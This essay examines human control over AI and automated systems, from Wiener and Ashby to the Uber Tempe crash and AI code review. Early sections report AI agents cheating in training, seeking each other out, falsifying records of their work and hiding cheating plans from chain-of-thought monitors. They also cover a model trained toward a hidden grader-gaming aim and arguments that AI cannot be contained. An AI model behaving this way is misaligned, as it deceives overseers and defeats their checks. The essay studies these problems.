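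Opacity matters more to the question of why the agents behaved this way. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had rewarded it. The company says this may have contributed to the incident. It also believes that agents learned to seek one another out because it had trained some of them to work in teams. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI produced them after the incident, and no controlled experiment supports either. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes, which is how Betley and colleagues isolated the cause of the behaviour they studied. For a model of this size, the experiment would be slow and expensive.

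### What interpretability can restore

Interpretability research tries to find out how a trained model produces its output. It is in effect a new attempt to build the tools that Winner looked for and did not find. One approach searches the network for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something a person can recognise. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how features affect one another in one of the Claude models. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, a feature for "rabbit" became active before the model began the line ending in that word. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They could therefore predict the effect of an intervention, which is better evidence of understanding than a persuasive explanation.

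The same study shows why asking a model to explain itself is not enough. The model added 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the sum along one path and working out its last digit along another. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. The researchers acknowledged that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

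Interpretability research has made some progress in explaining the surprising result that Betley and colleagues found. OpenAI researchers examined models with this kind of misalignment and found a feature that they connected with morally dubious characters in the training text. Strengthening the feature made a model's answers more misaligned, and weakening it had the opposite effect. This suggests why training a model on bad code can lead it to praise dictators, since both behaviors suit the same sort of character. Developers can also monitor the feature during training, although this would not reveal a fault that works through some other feature.

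Anthropic tested in 2025 whether such methods help people who do not know what they are looking for. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to get high scores from the automatic graders used in training, even where these rewarded absurd things such as chocolate in recipes. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three that could examine its internal activity and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only converse with it, did not. The result is encouraging for developers but discouraging for outsiders, who usually have only the fourth team's access. However, all the teams knew that something was wrong, an advantage that OpenAI's security staff did not have in early July 2026.

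Reading a model's chain of thought is easier than studying its network, and OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of it whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if an alert is severe and they can't show within 30 minutes that it is false. This restores a good deal of monitoring, but people still depend on systems they can't fully check. METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long records to examine and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also found that in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of what they appeared to have done.

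The notes are informative only while models have no incentive to disguise them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought openly stated a plan to cheat on a test. The OpenAI researchers who reported that case also tried penalising such statements during training. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote that it intended to. Developers who want to keep learning from the notes therefore have to leave incriminating ones unpenalised, even though training them away would make the model look better behaved.

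## Whether control has limits in principle

Most of the failures in OpenAI's tests were avoidable, but some arguments are meant to show that people cannot fully control certain machines, however well they design and watch them. Norbert Wiener based one such argument on the speed of machines. Another is based on the number of responses available to a supervisor, and a third on a theorem about what computers can calculate.

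### Wiener's argument from speed

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them, and that people can therefore always step in and change what they do. His counterexample was an IBM program that played draughts. It gave numerical weights to factors such as pieces won and freedom to move, and chose the move with the highest total. It sometimes stopped playing to search past games for the weights that best matched winning play. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

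Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he feared that they would often do so too late. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. Similarly, the owner of a fast machine may have a working off switch but not know when to use it.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

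1. People can correct a running machine only if they see that it is going wrong before the harm is done.
2. Some machines act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can see this in time.
3. People who use such a machine therefore depend entirely on the purpose they gave it beforehand.
4. People often describe their purposes incompletely.
5. Such a machine may therefore do exactly what they told it to do and produce something they did not want.

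Wiener imagined a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear missiles. Its designers could not train it on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country. Missiles made this worry topical because they left so little time for a human decision. Hong (2004) explains in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that a president who sent bombers had two or three hours to recall them, but would have only a few minutes to decide on a missile launch and could not recall the missiles.

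The argument is sound for machines that fit its second premise, but many machines don't fit it, and some that do are harmless. An airbag inflates before the driver can react and nobody can undo it, yet engineers can test it thoroughly because its purpose is simple. Designers can also make a machine slower or its actions reversible. Missiles are fast because governments wanted fast weapons, although Dafoe would point out that a government has little choice but to build them if its enemy has them. Wiener concluded that people should make sure the purpose they put into such a machine is what they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

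In another of his examples, the owner of an automatic bottle factory sets it to maximum productivity and goes bankrupt, because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His loss of control has little to do with speed, since he had plenty of time to check his warehouse but did not.

Wiener had one argument that would apply even to slow machines. He thought that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, although slaveholders want both in a slave. His example was a clever Greek slave, who must often have dominated his less intelligent Roman master. But the slave had a reason to outwit his master because he had aims of his own, and intelligence alone does not supply such aims. A chess program can beat its owner without resisting when she switches it off. A highly capable machine might still work against its owner if she had given it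 a badly chosen purpose, so this argument also depends on how well people can say what they want.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the draughts program, published a refutation in September 1960. In the excerpts reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that has not been put in, apart from rare malfunctions. He thought any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's own rules. The dispute also reached the general public. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM's experts assure readers that electronic brains will not take over the world.

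Samuel was right that his program's play followed from what he had put into it, but this does not mean he could foresee that play. He had supplied the learning procedure and still lost to the program. Similarly, the rules of chess determine which games are possible, but someone who has just learned them cannot predict how most of those games will go.

Wiener's argument also does not require a machine to have a will, since the bottle factory has none. Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" even describes how the harm can arise. The factory's owner asked for as many bottles as possible, and a warehouse full of bottles nobody would buy followed from that request, although he did not ask for it.

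Samuel (1981) returned to the dispute in draft comments on an earlier article by Wiener. He called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession", said they had proved largely unjustified, and accused those who shared them of "flaying the computer for man's failings". He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that machines were dangerous only because they embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings".

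Samuel and Wiener were closer than Samuel believed. Samuel wanted people to blame the programmer rather than the computer, and describing a purpose badly is one of the programmer's shortcomings. Wiener could have agreed, since he was asking whether the programmer would notice the mistake in time, and a mistake isn't easier to notice just because a human made it.

### The law of requisite variety

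The idea of requisite variety, which Chin and colleagues count among the conditions for control, comes from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. He stated it as a law in 1956. Let *D* be the number of different disturbances a controller may meet, *R* the number of responses she has, and *O* the number of different outcomes that remain when she responds as well as she can. Then

*O* ≥ *D* / *R*, or, in bits, log₂ *O* ≥ log₂ *D* − log₂ *R*.

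One bit distinguishes two possibilities, two bits distinguish four, and three bits distinguish eight.

The law holds if different disturbances lead to different outcomes whenever the controller gives the same response. Each response can then bring only one disturbance to a given outcome. A controller with two responses can bring at most two disturbances to the same outcome, so eight disturbances must lead to at least four different outcomes.

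Suppose a room is at 20 degrees on a mild day, and the weather can cool it by anything from 0 to 7 whole degrees. The heater has two settings. It is either off or adds 4 degrees. The caretaker's best plan is to leave it off for the four smaller losses and switch it on for the four larger ones:

| Heat lost (degrees) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heater** | off | off | off | off | on | on | on | on |
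| **Room temperature** | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 |

The weather has 3 bits of variety and the heater has 1, which leaves 2 bits, or four possible temperatures. A stronger or weaker heater with two settings could not do better. A heater with eight settings, from 0 to 7 degrees, could keep the room at 20 degrees in any weather, because 3 bits minus 3 bits is 0 bits, or a single temperature.

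The formula gives only a minimum. A caretaker with eight settings also has to know how cold it is outside. If she can't tell and so always uses the same setting, all eight temperatures remain. This is Wiener's point about ataxia again. The condition also doesn't apply everywhere. A deep cellar stays at much the same temperature whatever the weather, so its owner can keep wine there without any responses.

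The number of outcomes also matters less than whether they are acceptable. If the caretaker only wants the room to be between 17 and 20 degrees, her simple heater achieves this every time. Chin and colleagues allow a goal to be a set of states, so she fully controls that goal even though she cannot determine the exact temperature.

### Supervising a more versatile system

The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent as to the weather. Suppose the agent can handle a request in eight ways, each with a different result, and its supervisor can only accept the work or apply one standard correction. At least four results remain possible, so she cannot ensure that every request ends in the one she wants. Real agents can do far more than eight things, so the law seems to show that people cannot control a system much more versatile than they are.

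It does not show this, because some responses break the condition. If a supervisor must approve each action before the agent takes it, nothing happens when she refuses, whatever the agent proposed. She can block a thousand different harmful actions with one button, but she can't use it to get the job done well. The law therefore limits her ability to achieve a particular success much more than her ability to prevent harm. She still has to recognise harmful proposals, and the button has no effect on actions the agent has already taken.

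Designers can also change these numbers. If they restrict the agent to four ways of dealing with a request, its variety falls to 2 bits, and a supervisor with two responses may be able to reduce the results to two. If they instead leave the agent unchanged and give the supervisor four different corrections, 3 bits minus 2 bits leaves 1 bit, which is again two results. With eight suitable corrections, she could get the same result every time.

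Both remedies have drawbacks. A company that narrows an agent's task gives up some of the versatility it was paying for. Tools are more attractive because they can add variety that no person has. Chin and colleagues count reaction time, reach and how often a controller can intervene as parts of variety, and a program that checks every step an agent takes has far more of all three than someone who reads one record in a thousand. Their shepherd gains variety from his dog in the same way. He may know only a few whistles, but the dog makes the hundreds of small movements that keep the flock together.

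A sheepdog's movements count towards the shepherd's control only while the dog wants what he wants, or at least obeys his signals. Similarly, an AI system that monitors other AI systems adds to its users' control only while it shares their aims, or at least follows their instructions. METR's investigators could not fully rely on the agents that read the records of the Hugging Face attack for them, so they had to worry about those agents as well as the ones they were investigating.

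### The halting problem and harmful programs

A more versatile supervisor would not help if no general method could answer the question she faced. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that she would be in this position with a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the best human minds. Even assuming that people have already written an exact definition of harm in a programming language, they argue, no procedure could tell in advance whether an arbitrary program will cause harm.

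The argument builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever. Running the program is not enough, because one that is still going after a year may stop the next day or never. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved independently in the 1930s that no general method can solve the problem. In outline, if a program could always predict correctly whether programs stop, someone could write a second program that gets the prediction about itself and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

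Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose there is a test, Harm, that always determines correctly whether a given program with a given input will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and build a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches its harmful step only if *T* stops. It therefore causes harm if *T* stops on *I*, and not otherwise.
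4. Applying Harm to the new program would thus reveal whether *T* stops on *I*.
5. This would work for every *T* and *I*, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. No such test can exist.

For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and open the gates of a dam if it finds one. Christian Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 implies that no such number exists. Anyone with the perfect test could settle the conjecture by testing whether the program is dangerous to the people below the dam.

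Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program a computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. Judging what it will do would then be at least as hard as judging what every program will do. By their definition, containing a superintelligence requires a strategy that stops it whenever it would do harm and otherwise lets it act. They therefore conclude that containment is impossible.

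That definition requires a guard to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one, but people worried about harm may need only the first. A cautious guard could allow only the programs she had proved safe. She would refuse some harmless programs, but no harmful one would get past her. The theorem rules out a guard who never makes either kind of mistake. It doesn't rule out the cautious guard, though she may refuse too many programs to be useful.

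### Building only what people can check

The usual reply to the theorem is that designers can choose to write only programs whose safety they can check, so they don't have to judge arbitrary programs. For example, we can tell that a program that only adds two numbers will stop, even without a general solution to the halting problem. For software on which lives depend, such as train scheduling, engineers also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has certain properties.

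Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply and object that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, whereas people would write a superintelligence in a language that can express any program and would want it to tackle epidemics, poverty and climate change. The point about the language is weak, because a language that can express any program can also express programs that are easy to check. The point about what people want is better, since an agent that is useful because it can write and run whatever program a task requires could also write one that nobody knows how to judge.

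Even then, particular cases may be easier than the general one. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify these programs. When the paper was written, the best program found with five states, or internal settings, dated from 1989, and nobody had proved that no other could do better. An online collaboration proved it in 2024. The theorem did not prevent people from solving this case, but the proof came 35 years after the program was found, even though the program can be described in a few lines.

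A large language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. Each token takes a fixed amount of calculation, and developers limit how many the model may produce, so it always stops and the halting problem doesn't arise for the model by itself. People could in principle find out what the model does by trying every possible input, but in practice there are far too many to try. With 100,000 different tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

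People would also have to recognise harm in the answers. The theorem assumes an exact definition of harm, but nobody has one for text, since whether an answer is harmful can depend on who asked. Designers therefore cannot prove that a large model is safe, although the theorem does not rule out such a proof. Developers instead test a sample of prompts, and can miss something like the trigger phrase that Betley and colleagues trained into their model.

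The reply is correct about what designers could do, but the developers of large models have chosen to build systems they cannot check in this way, because those systems are so useful. This limit on their control comes from a choice that competition makes hard to reverse.

They can still apply the reply to the software around a model. Suppose a model prepares payments for a small business, and a separate twenty-line program refuses any payment that exceeds £100 or would take the day's total above £500. The owner can verify that program without understanding the model. She then knows the most she can lose in a day, though not whether the payments are sensible. Her guarantee holds only if the model has no other way to reach the bank account. OpenAI had also meant to keep its agents isolated and off the internet, but had left them a way out.

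Alfonseca and colleagues admit that people run billions of programs every day without any proof of safety. Nobody has proved that opening an app will not lead to a missile launch, yet people rightly open apps without fear. The theorem rules out a guarantee of zero risk, but control requires only that people reliably achieve their goals. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, since people trust phones because of long experience with them, and nobody has any experience with a superintelligence. But the theorem does not strengthen this doubt, which does not depend on anything Turing and Church proved.

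### Claims that AI is uncontrollable

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, drawing on results and opinions from several fields. He reports that researchers generally agree that nobody could keep a powerful AI confined indefinitely, but he notes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues holds "only for arbitrary programs".

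A consensus about machines that do not yet exist is weak evidence, since the researchers have had nothing to observe. The word "fully" also matters, because hardly anyone has full control of anything. A driver who might skid on black ice still controls her car well enough to get to work. To show that advanced AI is uncontrollable in a sense that should alarm people, Yampolskiy needs to show that they lack control they need. Chin and colleagues list him among the writers who define loss of control as losing control over the AI itself, but people could lose some of that control and still control their food supply or their elections.

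He has a stronger case if his point is about who has the burden of proof. An engineer who wants to open a bridge has to show that it will stand, and it is not enough that nobody has proved it will fall. Arguments like Wiener's and Ashby's do not prove that control is impossible, but we can use them to identify what the developer of a powerful AI would have to show. For instance, she would have to explain how people will notice a badly chosen purpose in time and what they can do about it.

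In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined how well academic writers support their claims about uncontrollable AI. They searched two large scholarly databases for articles on AI and existential risk, which includes the risk of human extinction. They found 233 entries, removed duplicates and irrelevant articles, and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

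A review of papers on whether AI could escape human control concluded that the question remains highly contested and that the papers make bold claims with little support. Many of the papers compare AI with a human rival, or define dangerous AI by mental states such as consciousness and self-awareness. One stipulates that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Few discuss the infrastructure AI needs, the power of the companies that own it, or what people and governments might do in response.

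This is a fair criticism of arguments that rely on machines becoming conscious. It does not affect the arguments from speed, variety or undecidability, because none of them assumes that machines are conscious. The review is also limited because Bareis and colleagues searched in September 2024, before the experiments and incidents of 2025 and 2026, and excluded work that had not been peer reviewed, the form in which AI researchers first publish many of their results.

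These predictions may be true even though they are unsupported, and Bareis and colleagues accept that nobody can prove or disprove them. The assumption that AI will remain controllable needs support too. Bareis and colleagues propose that researchers spend less time on the worst imaginable outcomes and more on how people build AI into their institutions, since any such outcome would depend on that. For example, a hospital can test whether its staff could treat patients for a week with its AI systems switched off, though it can't test today whether a superintelligence would obey them.

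## What happens to control when a task is handed over

A hospital that runs such a test is checking whether it could take back work it has handed to a machine. It probably bought the system to gain control over something, such as waiting times or missed tumours, and now worries about depending on it. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci (2020) names this pattern in *The Control Paradox*. People often introduce new technology to improve their control over a task, then understandably fear that the technology is taking control away from them. He sees a similar pattern in politics, where voters delegate power to representatives so that experts can run the country, and then feel powerless.

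### Delegating and ceding control

Di Nucci distinguishes controlling something from having control of it. The owner of a small restaurant who cooks every dish controls the cooking. If she hires a chef, she stops controlling it, but she may still have control of it, because she sets the menu, tastes the food and can dismiss the chef. She may even have more control than before, if she wants good food every evening and the chef cooks better than she does. The distinction removes part of the paradox, because people who hand over a task can easily mistake no longer carrying it out for having lost control of the result.

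Sometimes people who hand over a task do lose control of it. Di Nucci also distinguishes delegating control from ceding it, and in the restaurant example the difference seems to lie in what the owner keeps. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, treat a government's adoption of AI as a form of delegation. They ask whether people can understand the decisions, whether the government can reverse the delegation, and whether people can challenge the decisions. Suppose a tax office uses software to choose which returns to audit. It has delegated control rather than ceded it if its inspectors can explain a choice, could go back to choosing returns themselves, and will drop an audit when a taxpayer shows that the software made a mistake. It has ceded control if it has dismissed the inspectors and can only tell taxpayers that the computer picked them.

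These questions are about what people are able to do. The restaurant owner may be able to taste the food but never do it, and then she will not notice when the chef starts buying cheaper fish. Whether delegation preserves control therefore also depends on whether somebody actually checks the work, and how well.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why a person who is supposed to check an automated system may be unable to do so. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers often regard human operators as unreliable, so they automate as much of the work as they can. They leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, and expect them to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

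Taking over requires skill, and automation deprives operators of practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, much as the Polish doctors seem to have become worse at finding growths without AI. People also usually take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but there is no time for that in an emergency. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them manually, and that later generations would not have the same skills.

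Watching an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore have to add an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

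Bainbridge's most serious irony concerns judgement. A computer may control a process because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The operator then cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, partly because she lacks the requisite variety, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement of the results should be.

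Monitoring an automated system is impossible only where checking a decision is as hard as making it. Someone who could not solve a difficult sudoku can still check a finished one in a minute or two. Bainbridge also thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. Her argument is therefore strongest for systems that fail rarely, fail quickly, and produce output that is hard to judge.

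She suggested that operators could run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also argued that machines should fail obviously, because an automatic controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. A process that can go wrong within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience of handling problems.

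People are more than the weak part of such systems. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the variability of human performance, which engineers tend to treat as a liability, is what makes most of their procedures and automation work at all. Bainbridge had similarly argued that written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so a company trains its operators to follow instructions and then relies on their intelligence to fill the gaps.

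### The collision in Tempe

The first recorded death from a self-driving car, mentioned in The Living Library's description of Di Nucci's book, happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents.

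The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What happened |
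|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | Radar detected her for the first time |
| 5.2 | unknown object | The software predicted that she would stay where she was |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | vehicle or unknown object, alternating | It predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | It again predicted that she would stay still |
| 1.5 | unknown object | She was partly in the car's lane, and it planned to steer around her |
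| 1.2 | bicycle | She was fully in the car's path, and it suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | bicycle | It sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator turned the wheel |

Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard, or the operator was supposed to take over. But the software did not alert the operator when the second began. By the time it ended, the car could not avoid the woman within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

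The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and her last look down began about six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

It also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Bainbridge's half-hour limit cannot fully explain the distraction, because the streaming began at 9.16 p.m., before the car had reached a public road. Familiarity may explain more, since the operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

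The evidence fits Bainbridge's remarks about alarms better. About 19 minutes before the collision, the software warned the operator that it was going to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to an alarm, but the one for the collision came only 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an alert at the start of the one-second delay might have come too late. To be useful, it would have had to sound while the software was still changing its classification of what it had detected.

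Uber had removed other safeguards. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. It also set the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done less well, but even somewhat worse performance would have made a difference.

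Uber had delegated the driving to software and the supervision of that software to an employee, whom it hardly supervised. It could have found out that its operators were not watching the road, because a camera in each car filmed them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. But it checked the recordings infrequently, usually after somebody had reported a problem, and investigators found no evidence that it had ever looked at this operator's recordings.

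Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed nine months later, it had put a second person back in each car, installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and kept Volvo's automatic braking on. It had also removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep the record of an object's movements when the object was reclassified. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision. Uber could have made the testing safer from the start, and some of the changes required no new technology.

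### The responsibility gap

The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign blame. Philosophers have argued about who, if anyone, deserves blame when a machine that nobody is directly controlling does harm. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody does:

1. People can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she could predict its behaviour and had enough control over it.
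2. A machine that learns changes how it behaves as it gains experience, so neither its makers nor its operators can always predict or control what it will do.
3. Therefore, such machines will sometimes do harm for which people cannot fairly hold anyone responsible.

Matthias called this a responsibility gap. He thought societies would have to face it because he did not expect them to give up learning machines.

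The Tempe collision is a poor example of a responsibility gap. The software discarded the woman's earlier positions and suppressed braking because of rules that people at Uber had chosen. They also knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks, since Uber trained its operators to look out for them. Several people had enough knowledge and control to prevent the death, though none had complete knowledge or control. When many people share the blame, it may be hard to say how much each deserves, but they are still to blame.

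The experiment by Betley and colleagues comes closer. Experts did not expect that training a model to write insecure code would make it praise dictators. If a company had trained a product this way before anyone knew about the effect, and the product had done harm, the company could truthfully have said it had no reason to expect that harm. Now that the researchers have published the result, a company can no longer say so. Responsibility gaps can therefore close as people learn more, although new systems may open others.

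The first premise is also open to doubt. Someone who lets a dog off the lead in a playground cannot predict whether it will bite, but she is responsible if it does, because she knew it might and took the risk. Similarly, a company that releases a system it knows to be unpredictable is responsible for releasing it. Matthias could answer that this makes the company responsible for taking a risk, which may deserve less blame than deliberately causing the harm. This is reasonable about blame but matters less for compensation, which the law can require even from someone not at fault.

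Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that people can hold someone responsible in several ways, and that they can extend these practices to new technologies. For instance, they can demand an explanation or insist that somebody put things right, without first proving that anyone foresaw the harm. Tigard thinks people can even direct some of these responses at the machine itself. This suggestion is less convincing, because correcting a machine is hard to distinguish from repairing it, and a repair does not give a victim's family anyone who can answer for what happened. But he is right that the gap looks widest when responsibility means only blame.

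John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and welcomes some that arise from tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it may choose as well as anyone could and still feel guilty for the rest of her life. If a machine made the choice, nobody would have to carry that burden. This is a real benefit, but somebody still has to decide how the machine will rank patients, so part of the burden may only move from the doctor to a committee. Danaher's argument also does not support gaps where there was no tragic choice, as in Uber's case, because the company could have tested its cars safely without wronging anybody.

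### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define the kind of control that would prevent responsibility gaps. They called it meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, and proposed two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and recognises her own moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to be steering at the time, so a self-driving car could be under meaningful human control while all its passengers are asleep. Having a person at the wheel also does not guarantee this kind of control.

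The car in Tempe failed the tracking condition. The most important reason to brake was that a person was in danger, and the car's software did not respond to this reason when the person was crossing away from a crosswalk. It did respond to Uber's wish to avoid unnecessary braking, which is also a human reason. The tracking condition therefore needs a way of ranking reasons, because designers can build a system that responds faithfully to a less important reason and not to a more important one.

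The tracing condition is harder to apply. The operator had completed her training, and the NTSB found that she understood how the software worked, but the condition is useful only if the person also has a realistic chance to act on what she knows. Otherwise, a company could meet it by putting a trained employee in the driver's seat, and so make her responsible for failures that people in her position can rarely prevent. An attentive operator in Tempe probably had that chance, but Uber had given operators a job at which it should have expected many of them to fail. At the time, the company had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. A trace that goes beyond the operator therefore leads to the executives who set up the tests.

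In *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, Kuilman (2025) doubts that designers can easily meet either condition. A system can track the relevant reasons only if somebody has worked out which reasons are relevant, and no designer can know in advance every detail, value and group of people that will matter. Tracing tends to rely on who caused an outcome and who knew what. Kuilman thinks these facts do not settle who is responsible, because designers cannot account for dangers they do not know about, and because a technology can encourage a certain behaviour in its users without forcing it. He therefore wants the tracing condition to include norms about who ought to answer for what, and suggests that those who profit from a technology's influence on its users should answer for that influence.

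Kuilman's objection to tracking is right in general, but it does not excuse Uber, which knew about the danger and did not account for it in the software. His point about tracing fits the case well. A car that drives itself for most of an evening encourages its operator to look away, and Uber benefited from having only one person in each car. On Kuilman's view, the company should be held responsible for much of the operator's inattention. She is still partly responsible, because she broke a rule she knew and most people could have followed.

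Kuilman also proposes limiting how many people may use a system, so that society does not become too dependent on it to be able to change it. A further proposal is to give people ways, throughout the system's life, to contest how it works. These proposals would help the taxpayer who objects to an audit more than someone like the woman in Tempe, who was not a user and may not have known that the car was driving itself. Protecting people like her requires a regulator that examines the tests before they start, as the NTSB recommended to Arizona.

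### Reviewing what AI has written

The ironies of automation should be less serious for people who check written work than for people who supervise an automated car, because they can usually take as long as they like rather than having seconds to react. This assumes they get no more work than they can read.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company where the amount of work grew quickly. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. They measured how each developer's output changed after starting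 to use AI, and compared this with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same.

The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90 per cent of them. In their main estimate, He and colleagues find that AI use raised a developer's output by about 46 per cent. They are unsure of the exact size of the effect because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

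The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with, and the way the company reviewed code changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
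| a person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

These are percentages of a growing total, so people still commented on more changes than before. But the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew much faster. Combining the shares with the growth in volume puts it at roughly nine times its earlier level. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without comment. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading, but we cannot tell from the data how often it did.

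The researchers found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse fell slightly, and fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. These measures are coarse, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They miss many defects and give little indication of how easy the code will be to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit its use.

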